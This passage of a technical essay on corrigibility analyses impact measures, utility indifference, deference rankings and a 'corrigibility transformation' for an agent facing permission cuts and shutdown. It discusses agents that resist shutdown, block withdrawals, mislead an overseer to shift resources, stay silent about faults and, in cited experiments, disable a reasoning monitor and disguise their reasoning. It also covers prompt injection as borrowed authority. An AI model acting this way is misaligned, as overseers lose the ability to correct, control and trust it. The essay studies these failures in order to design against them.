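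Another commenter pointed out that knowing who caused a change isn't enough to decide whether the agent should accept it. If the owner of a vase breaks it to make a kaleidoscope, the agent should accept the pieces as the new desired state, but not if the owner broke it by accident. An overseer can also revoke a credential by accident, by clicking on the wrong line.

### Four ways to count a loss

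Designers could count every change as an impact, count only what the agent changes compared with doing nothing, exempt whatever an authorised overseer decides, or measure damage to the world with permissions held fixed. Each cell in the table below lists the agent's net payoff from doing what the administrator wants, followed by its payoff from the alternative. The weight λ is still 0.5 per unit of power.

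| What counts as an impact | Accept / prevent an imposed withdrawal | Comply with / ignore an unenforced request | Repair / leave the power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change since the morning | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| Departures from doing nothing | 2 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Departures from the overseer's decisions | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Damage, with permissions held fixed | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

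The row for the overseer's decisions assumes that she has told the agent to keep its machines running.

#### Count every change

Any exemption gives an agent something to exploit. If the measure doesn't penalize losses that the administrator orders, the agent has a reason to make other losses look as if she ordered them, or to persuade her to order them. An exemption also deliberately creates a kind of change that the measure misses. This conflicts with the standard that opens the 2018 post, taken from an earlier text on impact measures: the measure must capture so much that no clever strategy can produce a kind of change it misses.

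If the measure counts everything, designers also don't have to write human values into it. Turner wants an agent to be able to calculate its impact without knowing complicated facts about what people want, and it is hard to define a legitimate decision by an overseer without those facts. A commenter doubted that any measure could be free of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work.

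The drawback of counting such a restriction is what Turner calls clinginess. If other people's actions add to the agent's penalty, it gains by restraining those people. In the extreme case, it would take precautions everywhere it could reach. The agent in the table prevents the withdrawal for the same reason.

#### Count only departures from doing nothing

The stepwise inaction baseline exempts imposed restrictions without any concept of authority. The agent doesn't have to recognise the administrator or judge her motives, because it compares its action with a baseline that already includes whatever she is about to do. A forged order can't change the penalty unless the agent expects somebody to enforce it.

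Turner and colleagues give a further reason for this choice. They read each baseline as an assumption about what makes the world suitable for the correct goal. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that people have already made it suitable. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will do so, and for the stepwise version, that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. An administrator who notices a mistake and withdraws a credential fits the last assumption.

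The baseline counts complying with a request as an impact because the agent has to act, but it doesn't count a failing power supply, which it treats as one more process to leave alone.

#### Exempt what an authorised overseer decides

This answer comes closest to what the designers want, and they could build it in two ways. The simpler way is to waive the penalty for any change the overseer orders. The agent then gets 2 for complying with a request and 3 for ignoring it. The penalty no longer discourages compliance, but the lost task reward still does. Designers might compensate the agent for that loss.

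In the stronger version, the agent compares an action with carrying out the overseer's decisions and otherwise doing nothing, rather than with simply doing nothing. When the administrator asks for half of the machines and one credential, the baseline falls to 6 at once. If the agent ignores her, it has 4 units more than the baseline and incurs a penalty of 2. It therefore complies whenever λ · ΔP > G, the same condition as for a restriction she imposes. An expiring offer of restored access also stops being a problem, because accepting it matches the baseline.

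But the proofs about off-switches require that doing nothing never incur a penalty, and moving the baseline violates that requirement. An agent that stops while an order is pending now incurs a penalty, even if the order is a forgery the agent believes is genuine.

#### Measure damage with permissions held fixed

The last answer is a possible construction rather than an established method. Designers would choose a fixed set of permissions K, such as everything the company's staff can access, and calculate how well an agent with those permissions could pursue each auxiliary goal:

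Damage(s, a) = Σᵢ max(0, Qᵢᴷ(s, ∅) − Qᵢᴷ(s, a))

Qᵢᴷ is the attainable utility of goal i for this imaginary agent. Revoking the data agent's credential doesn't change K, so the method never counts it as an impact, whether the administrator does it herself or the agent complies with a request. Deleting the archive of customer records does count, because no permission could restore it. The method distinguishes a decision about access from damage to the thing accessed, which no choice of baseline does.

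AUP already has something similar for corrections to the agent's goal. Turner notes that the details of the agent's own goal do not affect how well it could pursue its auxiliary goals, so the measure gives the agent no reason to favour or oppose a change of goal.

However, a penalty that excludes the loss of permissions also excludes keeping or stealing them. The agent in the table blocks the withdrawal because no penalty offsets the task reward it saves. To prevent this, designers would have to add a separate penalty for gains in the agent's actual power. The combination would discourage blocking, leave compliance unpenalised and still count the deleted archive as an impact, and so would answer part of Krakovna's objection to penalising gains alone. But it would also penalise repairing the power supply, because the repair leaves the agent with more power than inaction would.

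Designers would also have to decide what counts as a permission, which is probably the first place an agent would look for a gap in the measure. An agent could encrypt the archive and keep the key, for example. This would count as damage to the archive if K excludes the key, but only as a change in who can open it if K includes every key.

### How could a system recognise an authorised restriction?

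Exempting the overseer's decisions requires some way to recognise them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 primary sources on when an agent may use a tool on somebody's behalf. Its framework is for deciding whether a person has authorised the agent's action, but much of it also applies to an order that restricts the agent.

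They separate authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether the sender may make it. Authority passes from a human user, through the organisation that runs the system, to a main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. In a well-designed system, it can only narrow along the way. The organisation's policy can also forbid something a user asks for. In the data job, a salesperson might be entitled to stop the agent from merging her own customers' records, but not to make it delete a credential that other teams rely on.

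The system also has to track where each instruction came from. A customer might type into the address field that the administrator wants the agent to release its machines. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads as data contains instructions. Surapani and colleagues describe it as untrusted content borrowing a human's authority. They recommend checking both the chain of authority and the origin of the content when an agent tries to use a tool. Software outside the agent would make this check, because they don't treat the agent as a trusted judge.

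The review found that few documented systems can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards. The main gaps include enforcement while the system runs and limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions. An exemption would have both weaknesses. For example, a series of small, authorised transfers could move most of an agent's machines elsewhere without any single transfer looking unusual.

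#### How sure does the agent need to be?

Suppose the agent assigns a probability q that a request is genuine, and the moved baseline is the power it expects to have if it obeys genuine orders only. In the running example, that baseline is 10 − 4q. Complying leaves the agent with a power of 6 and a net payoff of 2q. Ignoring the request leaves it with 10 and a net payoff of 3 − 2q. The agent complies when q is above 0.75, and in general when

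q > 1/2 + G / (2 · λ · ΔP)

A higher λ lowers the threshold towards one half but never below it. If a forger can make an order look more likely to be genuine than not, a large enough λ will make the agent obey it.

By this calculation, the agent also has a reason to check whether an order is genuine. At q = 0.7, it ignores the order and nets 1.6. If it could ask the administrator first, it would comply only if the order was genuine, for an average of 2.3. This assumes that asking doesn't reduce its payoff and that the agent can't stop her orders from reaching it.

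#### Requests tied to circumstances

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the shutdown button of earlier work with a request and limits the problem to specified circumstances, C. In C, the agent should shut down when someone asks it to and should not try to prevent such requests. It should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The definition adapts easily to partial restrictions. For example, C might include any request from the administrator about machines her team owns, except in the few seconds when stopping would corrupt a table. Designers could then list the cases in which they want the agent to comply, without first settling what makes authority legitimate.

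Thorstad also drops the usual requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. The same reasoning, applied to restrictions, would allow an agent to report its own faults.

The paper argues that a request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. A request is also evidence that something may be wrong, so it makes continuing less attractive to an agent that cares about the harm the overseer is worried about.

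The data agent would need a different reward for this to work. Its reward counts merged entries whether or not they belong together, so learning that it has merged two different customers doesn't reduce the reward it expects from continuing. Thorstad accepts that the argument needs agents with some concern for people's preferences, but replies that anyone who assumes agents will have almost none must defend that assumption too. AUP can't rely on such concern, because its purpose is to limit the harm when designers specify the wrong reward.

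Some evidence from language models suggests that the form of a request matters. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still managed to answer later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its figure to 2%.

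In a follow-up by DeepMind's interpretability team, three models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explained how to shut down, and also when they gave the reason for it. None of these models had a power penalty, and the experiments didn't test whether the models would reject an order from someone without authority. But the results suggest that some apparent resistance comes from a conflict between instructions, which a clearer request can resolve.

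### Turner's dilemma over other people's effects

Even if a system could recognise every genuine order, the agent might have influenced the person who gave it. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, an earlier post by Turner, illustrates this with a machine, Ma, and a person, Hugh. Ma pushes a vase to the left, and Hugh then decides to break it. If the measure compares this outcome with a world in which Ma never acted, where the vase survives, it penalises Ma for Hugh's decision.

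Turner first tries to fix this by having Hugh behave in the comparison world as if he had seen Ma act. But in that world nobody has pushed the vase within Hugh's reach, so he can't break it and Ma is still blamed. The final formula makes a fresh comparison at each turn and counts only the side effects for which Ma is responsible. Hugh's decisions no longer count against Ma, which removes the reason an agent has to suppress people when it is penalized for their effects. But Ma can now avoid penalties by getting Hugh to do its "dirty work".

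In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argues that AUP escapes the dilemma because the stepwise baseline already includes whatever people would do anyway, so the agent has no general reason to stop them. People's predicted reactions to the agent's current action do count, so it can't act through them without penalty. The argument holds for decisions people would make without the agent. When the agent can influence the decision, the result depends on how designers treat that influence.

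#### Moving resources to an ally

Suppose the administrator has no plans to restrict the data agent, so it would finish the day with a payoff of 3. The sales team runs another agent that merges the same customer records and has no power penalty, so it can rent any number of machines. The data agent's reward counts merged entries regardless of which agent merges them. At noon, the data agent sends the administrator a misleading report that its own machines are unreliable. She moves half of its compute and one credential to the sales agent, which then expands on its own. The data agent's power falls from 10 to 6, but its payoff rises to 4.

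With a symmetric penalty and the stepwise baseline, sending the report leaves the agent with 4 fewer units of power than sending nothing. The penalty of 2 reduces its payoff to 2, so it doesn't send the report. If the penalty exempts the administrator's decisions, the transfer incurs no penalty and the agent gets the full 4. It also gets 4 under an increases-only penalty on its own power, and under the measure with fixed permissions, because nothing has broken. A measure based on the agent's own task would detect the rise in its expected reward from 3 to 4, but exempting her decisions would cancel that too.

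Checking the administrator's authority doesn't help here, because she did order the transfer and may be entitled to do so. A system could treat the transfer as two decisions, one restricting the data agent and one giving access to the sales agent, and exempt only the restriction. But the data agent's penalty doesn't include the sales agent's power, so designers would first have to decide whose gains to count, as with the helpers in Armstrong's examples.

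Even the symmetric penalty works only under favourable conditions. If the sales agent promised to carry out any task the data agent asked for, the data agent's measured power might not fall, and the transfer would again go unpenalised. A commenter under Turner's earlier post pointed out that influence on people takes time to have an effect. If the comparison stops before the administrator moves the machines, her decision is part of the baseline by the time she makes it. Turner replied that his formula extends both branches indefinitely, which requires a model of how she will react.

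#### Advice, pressure and deception

Even if the report is true and the sales agent would do the work better with those machines, the symmetric penalty is still 2, so the agent doesn't tell the administrator. Penalizing the agent for the administrator's decisions therefore deters honest advice as much as deception.

One possible compromise is to exempt only decisions the overseer would have made without hearing from the agent. The data agent would then get 2 for the misleading report and 3 for sending nothing, so it would send nothing. But this also removes the exemption when the agent reports its own fault. In the earlier example of the wrongly merged customers, staying silent would again score higher than reporting by 2.4, compared with 0.8 under a full waiver.

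The two reports differ in whether the agent informed the administrator or misled her, which can't be determined from the change in the agent's power or the cause of that change. Turner asked how a measure without human values could distinguish a machine that makes Hugh break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something after which Hugh chooses to break it. The commenter was more hopeful and suggested that penalizing an agent for human reactions might teach it to avoid undue influence, since preventing people from acting is itself a large effect. Turner didn't know how to count that effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset it.

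The same post suggests borrowing from the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit for a joint result among its contributors. The agent might use this to work out how much of the transfer it caused, but not whether its contribution was acceptable. Turner had come to think it less likely that a concise solution could avoid difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable, though he had worked on the problem only briefly.

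## Can acceptance of restrictions be secured by other means?

A power penalty affects acceptance only indirectly, by changing what the agent stands to gain or lose. Designers can also target acceptance directly by compensating the agent for what it loses under a restriction, ranking deference to people above its other objectives, rewarding it as if nobody could correct it, or giving it an objective that measures people's power instead of its own.

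The data job provides two test cases: the withdrawal of resources that the administrator imposes at one o'clock, and her request for the same resources, which she can't enforce. The papers that proposed these designs deal mostly with shutdown and changes of goal, so the calculations for the data job extend the designs to cases for which those papers contain no proofs or tests.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

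Stuart Armstrong, who also devised the helper examples, proposed utility indifference in 2010. Designers add a bonus to the agent's reward when a restriction takes effect, equal to what the agent loses from the restriction. Without a power penalty, the restriction lowers the data agent's payoff from 3 to 2, so the bonus is 1. The agent then gets 3 whether it accepts or prevents an imposed withdrawal, and whether it complies with a request or ignores it.

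With a symmetric penalty, the agent already accepts the withdrawal without compensation. But if it complies with the request, it loses 1 in task reward and incurs a penalty of 2, so the compensation has to be 3.

| Payment needed | No penalty | Increases-only | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed withdrawal | 1 | None | None |
| Unenforced request | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under a symmetric penalty, the reward needed for the agent to comply with a request is generally G + λ · ΔP. If designers raise λ to deter the agent from blocking restrictions, they must also give it a larger reward for handing things back.

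Too much compensation can instead give the agent a reason to provoke a withdrawal. Without a power penalty, compensation of 3 would make a restricted day worth 5 to the agent and an ordinary day only 3, so it could gain by merging a few records badly to provoke the withdrawal. The symmetric penalty happens to cancel this incentive. Provoking the withdrawal lowers the agent's power by 4 compared with doing nothing, and the resulting penalty of 2 brings its total back to 3. But if the comparison ends before one o'clock, the loss of power isn't counted, and provoking the withdrawal is worth 5 again.

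Even if the compensation is exactly right, the agent has no preference between complying and refusing, so a small advantage to either can decide what it does. If handing over the machines takes a few minutes in which the agent could have earned 0.05, it ignores the request. Designers could add 0.1 to the compensation to be safe, but the agent would then gain from provoking a restriction whenever it loses less than 0.1 by doing so.

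The compensation also has to change as the job progresses. By three o'clock, most of the records are merged and the agent might lose only 0.4 from the same restriction, so a fixed compensation of 1 would give it a reason to seek the restriction. Designers could have the agent calculate the compensation from its own forecasts, but an indifferent agent still has no reason to keep the administrator's controls working or to tell her about a fault. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) similarly argues that indifference methods remove some incentives to resist shutdown but don't ensure that the agent is honest or that the systems it builds will also accept shutdown.

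### Putting deference first

Nayebi instead gives the agent a strong reason to defer. The basic model is a single-round off-switch game. The agent can carry out a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait for a person's decision. If it waits, the person replies ON to allow the action or OFF to shut the agent down.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate objectives. The example weights below satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact above zero is 0.4.

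| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 12 |
| Access to the off-switch | Minus any change in the probability that the switch works | 9 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 7 |
| Low impact | Minus the average absolute change in auxiliary values | 6 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

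The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for an agent that can't observe everything, and it is symmetric. On its own, it could give the agent a reason to resist people's decisions. Nayebi prevents this by requiring gaps between the weights. Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights in the order of the table and B for the most the task can be worth, the condition that protects deference is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B · α₅

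The proof compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of not waiting. In the worst case, the agent waits but lies, has the largest possible impact and does as badly as possible at its task, which totals 12 − 7 − 6 − 1 = −2. In the best case without waiting, it tells the truth, has no impact and does its task perfectly, which totals −12 + 7 + 1 = −4. Waiting still scores higher, so the impact penalty can't override deference even at its maximum. If the weight on deference were only 10, waiting would total −4 and not waiting −2, and the proof would fail. The weight on the off-switch isn't in the condition because waiting never damages the switch.

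These proofs are about an agent that chooses the best policy for these scores, and Nayebi doesn't report experiments. Another theorem covers an agent that has learned the scores imperfectly. With the example weights and a combined learning and planning error of 0.01, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most about 3%.

The guarantee is harder to extend to many rounds, because deferring now must outweigh everything that might follow. Raising the weights can achieve this only if the agent heavily discounts the future, with a discount factor γ below 1/3 at best and below 1/6 for the example weights. Otherwise, designers have to limit the size of the rewards. The planner that passed the Correction level used a γ of 0.996, well above both limits.

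#### The two cases under Nayebi's design

The agent accepts the imposed withdrawal. If it wants to copy the credential before one o'clock, it has to propose this and wait for the administrator, who can refuse. The protection depends on her understanding what she approves. In Nayebi's example, a person always replies ON, and the agent defers perfectly but still does harm.

The withdrawal still counts against the agent, because Nayebi's impact term compares the world after each move with an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it was. A loss that happens by default is therefore a change, much as it is with a starting-state baseline. Nayebi leaves the auxiliary goals open, but one example is preserving the power supply, which is close to what an overseer might cut. If the withdrawal lowers the auxiliary values by 0.4 on average, the agent loses 6 × 0.4 = 2.4.

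The ranking stops the agent from acting on this by itself, but the agent can still choose what to tell people. Suppose it has merged the wrong customers, and reporting the fault would make the administrator withdraw its access. Silence earns the full truthfulness score because the agent hasn't said anything false. Reporting would lower its total score by 2.4, while the task can change the total by at most 2, so the agent says nothing. Another of Nayebi's weight conditions ensures this by making it worth more to avoid even the smallest impact than to complete the whole task. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information and relies on the low-impact objective to prevent harm in such cases, but here that objective favours leaving the information out.

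A request to hand back resources is harder still. The agent gets +1 for deference whether it proposes to delete the credential or to go on merging records, as long as it waits for approval, so its choice depends on the lower objectives. If the whole job is worth 1, deleting the credential and releasing the machines reduces the agent's task reward by about 0.33 and adds about 2.4 to its impact penalty, so it proposes to continue merging. The administrator can refuse only by replying OFF, which shuts the agent down, because she has no reply that means "continue with half the machines".

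Designers could add such a reply and have software outside the agent carry it out, which would turn the request into an imposed restriction, and the agent accepts those. The designers would also have to extend the objective that protects the off-switch, because it covers only the administrator's ability to shut the agent down. An approved action that broke her permissions console but left the switch alone would still get a perfect score. Adding a similar term for the console, worth 1 when a withdrawal command works and 0 when it doesn't, would fix this.

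Nayebi's version for many rounds has a similar feature, a meter from 0 to 1 that tracks how much control people have lost. Designers decide how much each action raises the meter, and a corrigible agent must not raise the meter's expected value above what it would be if the agent did nothing. Designers could assign a high value to tampering with permissions, but they would have to anticipate each kind of tampering.

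### Acting as if nobody could send a correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid such lists. The method turns nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, which Hudson defines as changes to the agent's goal, including shutdown. People send updates through designated channels, such as an official stop signal.

The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost. An agent that wants to keep its goal would then simply refuse, so it has no reason to spend effort on hiding from people or disabling their equipment. Next, the designers replace its reward. For each action, the agent gets the total reward that it predicts it would earn under the original goal if it took that action and refused any update. It gets this reward whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

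R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts, and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses

Here a₀ is the action combined with a refusal, and Q is its predicted long-run value under the original goal. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action and cares about nothing after that, so it gains nothing by surviving as the same agent. The predictions still lead it to act sensibly over the long run.

Suppose the data agent can carry on merging records or first spend time on a workaround that would stop the administrator from withdrawing its access. The workaround reduces the value of its work by 0.2, and δ is 0.1. If the administrator's withdrawal of access counts as an update, the agent predicts 3 for carrying on, as though it could refuse the withdrawal, and gets 3.1 for carrying on and accepting. The workaround is worth 2.9. The agent therefore accepts the withdrawal even without a power penalty.

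#### Does a permission cut count as an update?

Hudson defines an update as a change to the agent's goal, so a permission cut is not an update. The mathematics separates the goal from the rest of the state of the world, which includes credentials and servers. If the agent refuses all updates, it keeps its goal but still loses the credential, so its predictions include the loss.

| | Carry on | Build the workaround |
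|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 2 | 2.8 |
| Transformed goal, withdrawal counts as an update | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Transformed goal, withdrawal doesn't count | 2.1 | 2.9 |

In the last row, the agent accepts every change to its goal but protects its access to the database. This follows from Hudson's proof that the transformed goal favours the same basic actions as the original. That property is useful because the agent performs just as well when nobody sends an update, but it also means that if the original goal favoured building workarounds against a permission cut, the transformed goal does too.

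Designers could extend the refusal option to permission cuts, so that the agent makes its predictions as if it could refuse those as well. They could also combine a cut with a change of goal and send both through the designated channel. Hudson allows for updates that affect an agent's goal and its capabilities at once. Hudson also proves that the agent doesn't try to avoid updates that interrupt an action and change what happens next. That result seems to cover a combined update.

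Another option is to transform a goal that includes a symmetric penalty. Hudson mentions AUP as a possible complement to the transformation, because an agent might do damage before anyone can send an update or might block one by accident. In the data job, the workaround would keep 4 units of power that the agent would otherwise lose, so the penalty would lower the workaround's value from 2.8 to 0.8. Carrying on is still worth 2, so the agent would prefer it, and the transformed goal keeps this preference. The penalty would then protect imposed cuts in power, while the transformation would protect changes of goal.

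This combination doesn't help with a request to transfer money or shut down machines. Under the transformed goal, the bonus is for accepting an update, which is a yes-or-no choice the agent makes alongside its other actions. Transferring money or shutting down machines is a separate action with a lower predicted value than carrying on. The agent therefore hands resources back only if a "yes" is enough for outside software to take them.

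#### What the tests show

Hudson first tested shutdown in a gridworld. To reach a goal worth 32, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down unless it first pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one of the tiles used the designated channel. The agent was supposed to disable the undesignated tile, accept a shutdown from the designated one and otherwise go straight to the goal. Hudson trained each of five set-ups 64 times and tested them with both tiles active and with the undesignated tile already disabled.

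In a second gridworld, the agent collected fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit.

| Set-up | Shutdowns accepted, both tiles active | Shutdowns accepted, one tile active | Updates accepted with fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Small bonus for accepting | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Large bonus for accepting | 9% | 9% | 74–96% |
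| Unable to refuse | 0% | 2% | 30–65% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 92% | 95–98% |

The transformed agents accepted about as many shutdowns as they could, given that the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time. The agents that couldn't refuse looked for other ways to avoid shutdown. They pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 63% of the runs with both tiles active and 80% of those with one. In the fruit world, they mostly avoided supervised fruit. This matters for overseers who plan to impose every restriction in software, because an agent that can't refuse a restriction may still stop it from being sent.

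The bonus set-ups are a rough test of whether rewarding an agent gets it to accept restrictions. A bonus of 2 made no difference to shutdown, and a bonus of 128, four times the value of the goal, barely helped. Hudson points out that the best strategy with the large bonus would have been to keep stepping on the tile until a signal came, but the agents didn't learn it. In the fruit world, a large bonus worked much better, but agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit, which is the problem with rewarding acceptance too much.

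Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, with instructions to cheat. A monitor read the model's reasoning, and the model had been told that its code wouldn't run if the monitor detected the plan. When the prompt offered a command to disable the monitor, the models used it in 73.4% of cases on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1.0%. The share of cases in which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The transformation is meant only to stop the models from avoiding correction, and they still cheated about as often.

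This result is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers, because the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though the model would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Much of the drop could therefore come from models following a direct instruction. Hudson expects that applying the transformation in training would make the behaviour more robust, but that experiment has not been done.

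The method also shares a weakness with utility indifference. If the agent loses nothing by blocking updates, the transformed goal gives it no reason not to block them, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that it always loses at least a little by doing so. An extended version penalises the agent for building helpers that don't accept updates themselves. This version assumes that designers already have a list of the actions that create such helpers, so Armstrong's objection about defining a helper in advance applies here too.

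### Measuring people's power instead of the agent's

All of these designs give an agent its own task and then try to stop that task from interfering with its acceptance of restrictions. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham instead replace the task with the sole objective of preserving and increasing the power of the people around the agent. They describe this agent in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

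They measure a person's power by considering many goals the person might have. For each goal g, the agent estimates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for people's mistakes and limited knowledge. In the 2026 version, the person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable choices count for more than unreliable ones. If the person can choose among k outcomes and achieve any of them for certain, the formula gives log₂ k. The agent combines this figure across people and over time and tends to choose actions that make the total larger.

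The agent's own power isn't in the formula and matters only to the extent that people can do more with the agent's help. Suppose the administrator can achieve any of four outcomes while the agent has full access, and any of four others if she takes back half the machines for a different job. If the agent accepts whatever she decides, she can choose among all eight, which gives her 3 bits of power. If it prevents her from withdrawing the machines or ignores her request for them, she can choose among only four, which gives her 2 bits.

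The agent therefore has the same reason to accept a restriction that a person imposes as to carry out one that she requests, because both leave the choice with her. It might check with her first. In a small model in the 2026 paper, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the agent does best by asking for one confirmation and then obeying.

#### Why such an agent might still resist

Removing the agent's power from the objective doesn't make the agent indifferent to losing it, because an agent that maximises people's power needs some power of its own to do so. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to give the agent incentives to protect "itself from harm and disempowerment" along with people, and they list this among the desirable incentives.

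In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out when this leads to resistance. The agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has more power while the agent is running, because it helps her. They show that for most settings, the agent disables the destroy button, since using it would end that help permanently. The agent usually leaves the pause button enabled, but disables it too if it expects people to use the buttons too often, or if they would lose too much power without its help.

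For partial restrictions, this suggests that the agent would accept a temporary sandbox or the loss of a credential that the administrator can easily reissue. It would be more likely to resist a restriction that nobody could reverse. It would also resist more as it became more useful, or came to *believe* that it had.

That belief is a problem when an overseer acts because the agent has made a mistake. If the data agent has merged different customers' records without noticing, it overestimates how much its work helps people. The administrator withdraws its access because of this error, which is missing from the agent's model of the world. The agent may therefore conclude that the withdrawal would disempower her and block it for her sake. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce inaccurate world models that lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts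 to find failures in the whole approach.

The administrator also has no special authority under this objective. Heitzig and Potham require the combined measure to treat everyone alike and give extra weight to people with little power. With the setting they chose in 2025, taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice is worse than any gain to another person who already has at least one such choice. Suppose a clerk's only choice is whether to approve the merges the agent proposes. If withdrawing the machines would end that choice, the agent could side with the clerk against the administrator, however much she would gain from getting them back.

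The objective doesn't directly limit the agent's gains in power either. Heitzig and Potham describe how an agent that does research and shares its findings might end up with more power than the people it helps, because only the agent understands some of the results. They leave open whether this would be a problem if people's power was growing too. A penalty only on increases in the agent's power could limit such gains without discouraging the agent from handing resources back, though it would have the same loopholes that helpers exploit.

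The evidence so far concerns helpfulness. In a 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham put an agent and a simulated person in a gridworld with a locked door. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. The experiment contained no restriction or off-switch. The two-button result is mathematical and applies to a very small model, and Heitzig and Potham present several of the agent's other expected behaviours as hypotheses.

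#### Making correction the only goal

Potham and Max Harms had also argued, in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), for making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. Heitzig and Potham contrast that approach with their own, in which they hope corrigibility will emerge from a broader concern for people's power.

With such a target, the data agent would aim to help the administrator correct and control it, and would merge records only because she wants it to. Complying with her request and accepting her withdrawal would both directly achieve that aim. So would telling her about the wrongly merged customers, even if she responded by restricting the agent, because she can't correct a fault she doesn't know about. The agent would need no compensation for lost task reward, because it would have no separate task reward.

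Unlike the measure of everyone's power, a target of this kind can specify which people's corrections count. The clerk's interests would then affect the agent's behavior through the administrator's decisions. The choice of those people would matter much more, because the agent would have no independent reason to refuse a harmful instruction from them.

The agent could still value its own power as a means of staying correctable. For example, it might object to a sandbox that cut off its only connection to the administrator, because she could then no longer give it instructions. It would have reason to explain this to her and then comply if she still wanted the sandbox, since resisting would defeat the agent's purpose.

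Giving a system this goal is difficult. A reward for obeying the administrator could instead teach it to win her approval, or to steer her towards requests that are easy to fulfil. Designers would have to distinguish helping her decide from deciding for her. Turner couldn't build this same judgement about acceptable influence into a measure of impact.
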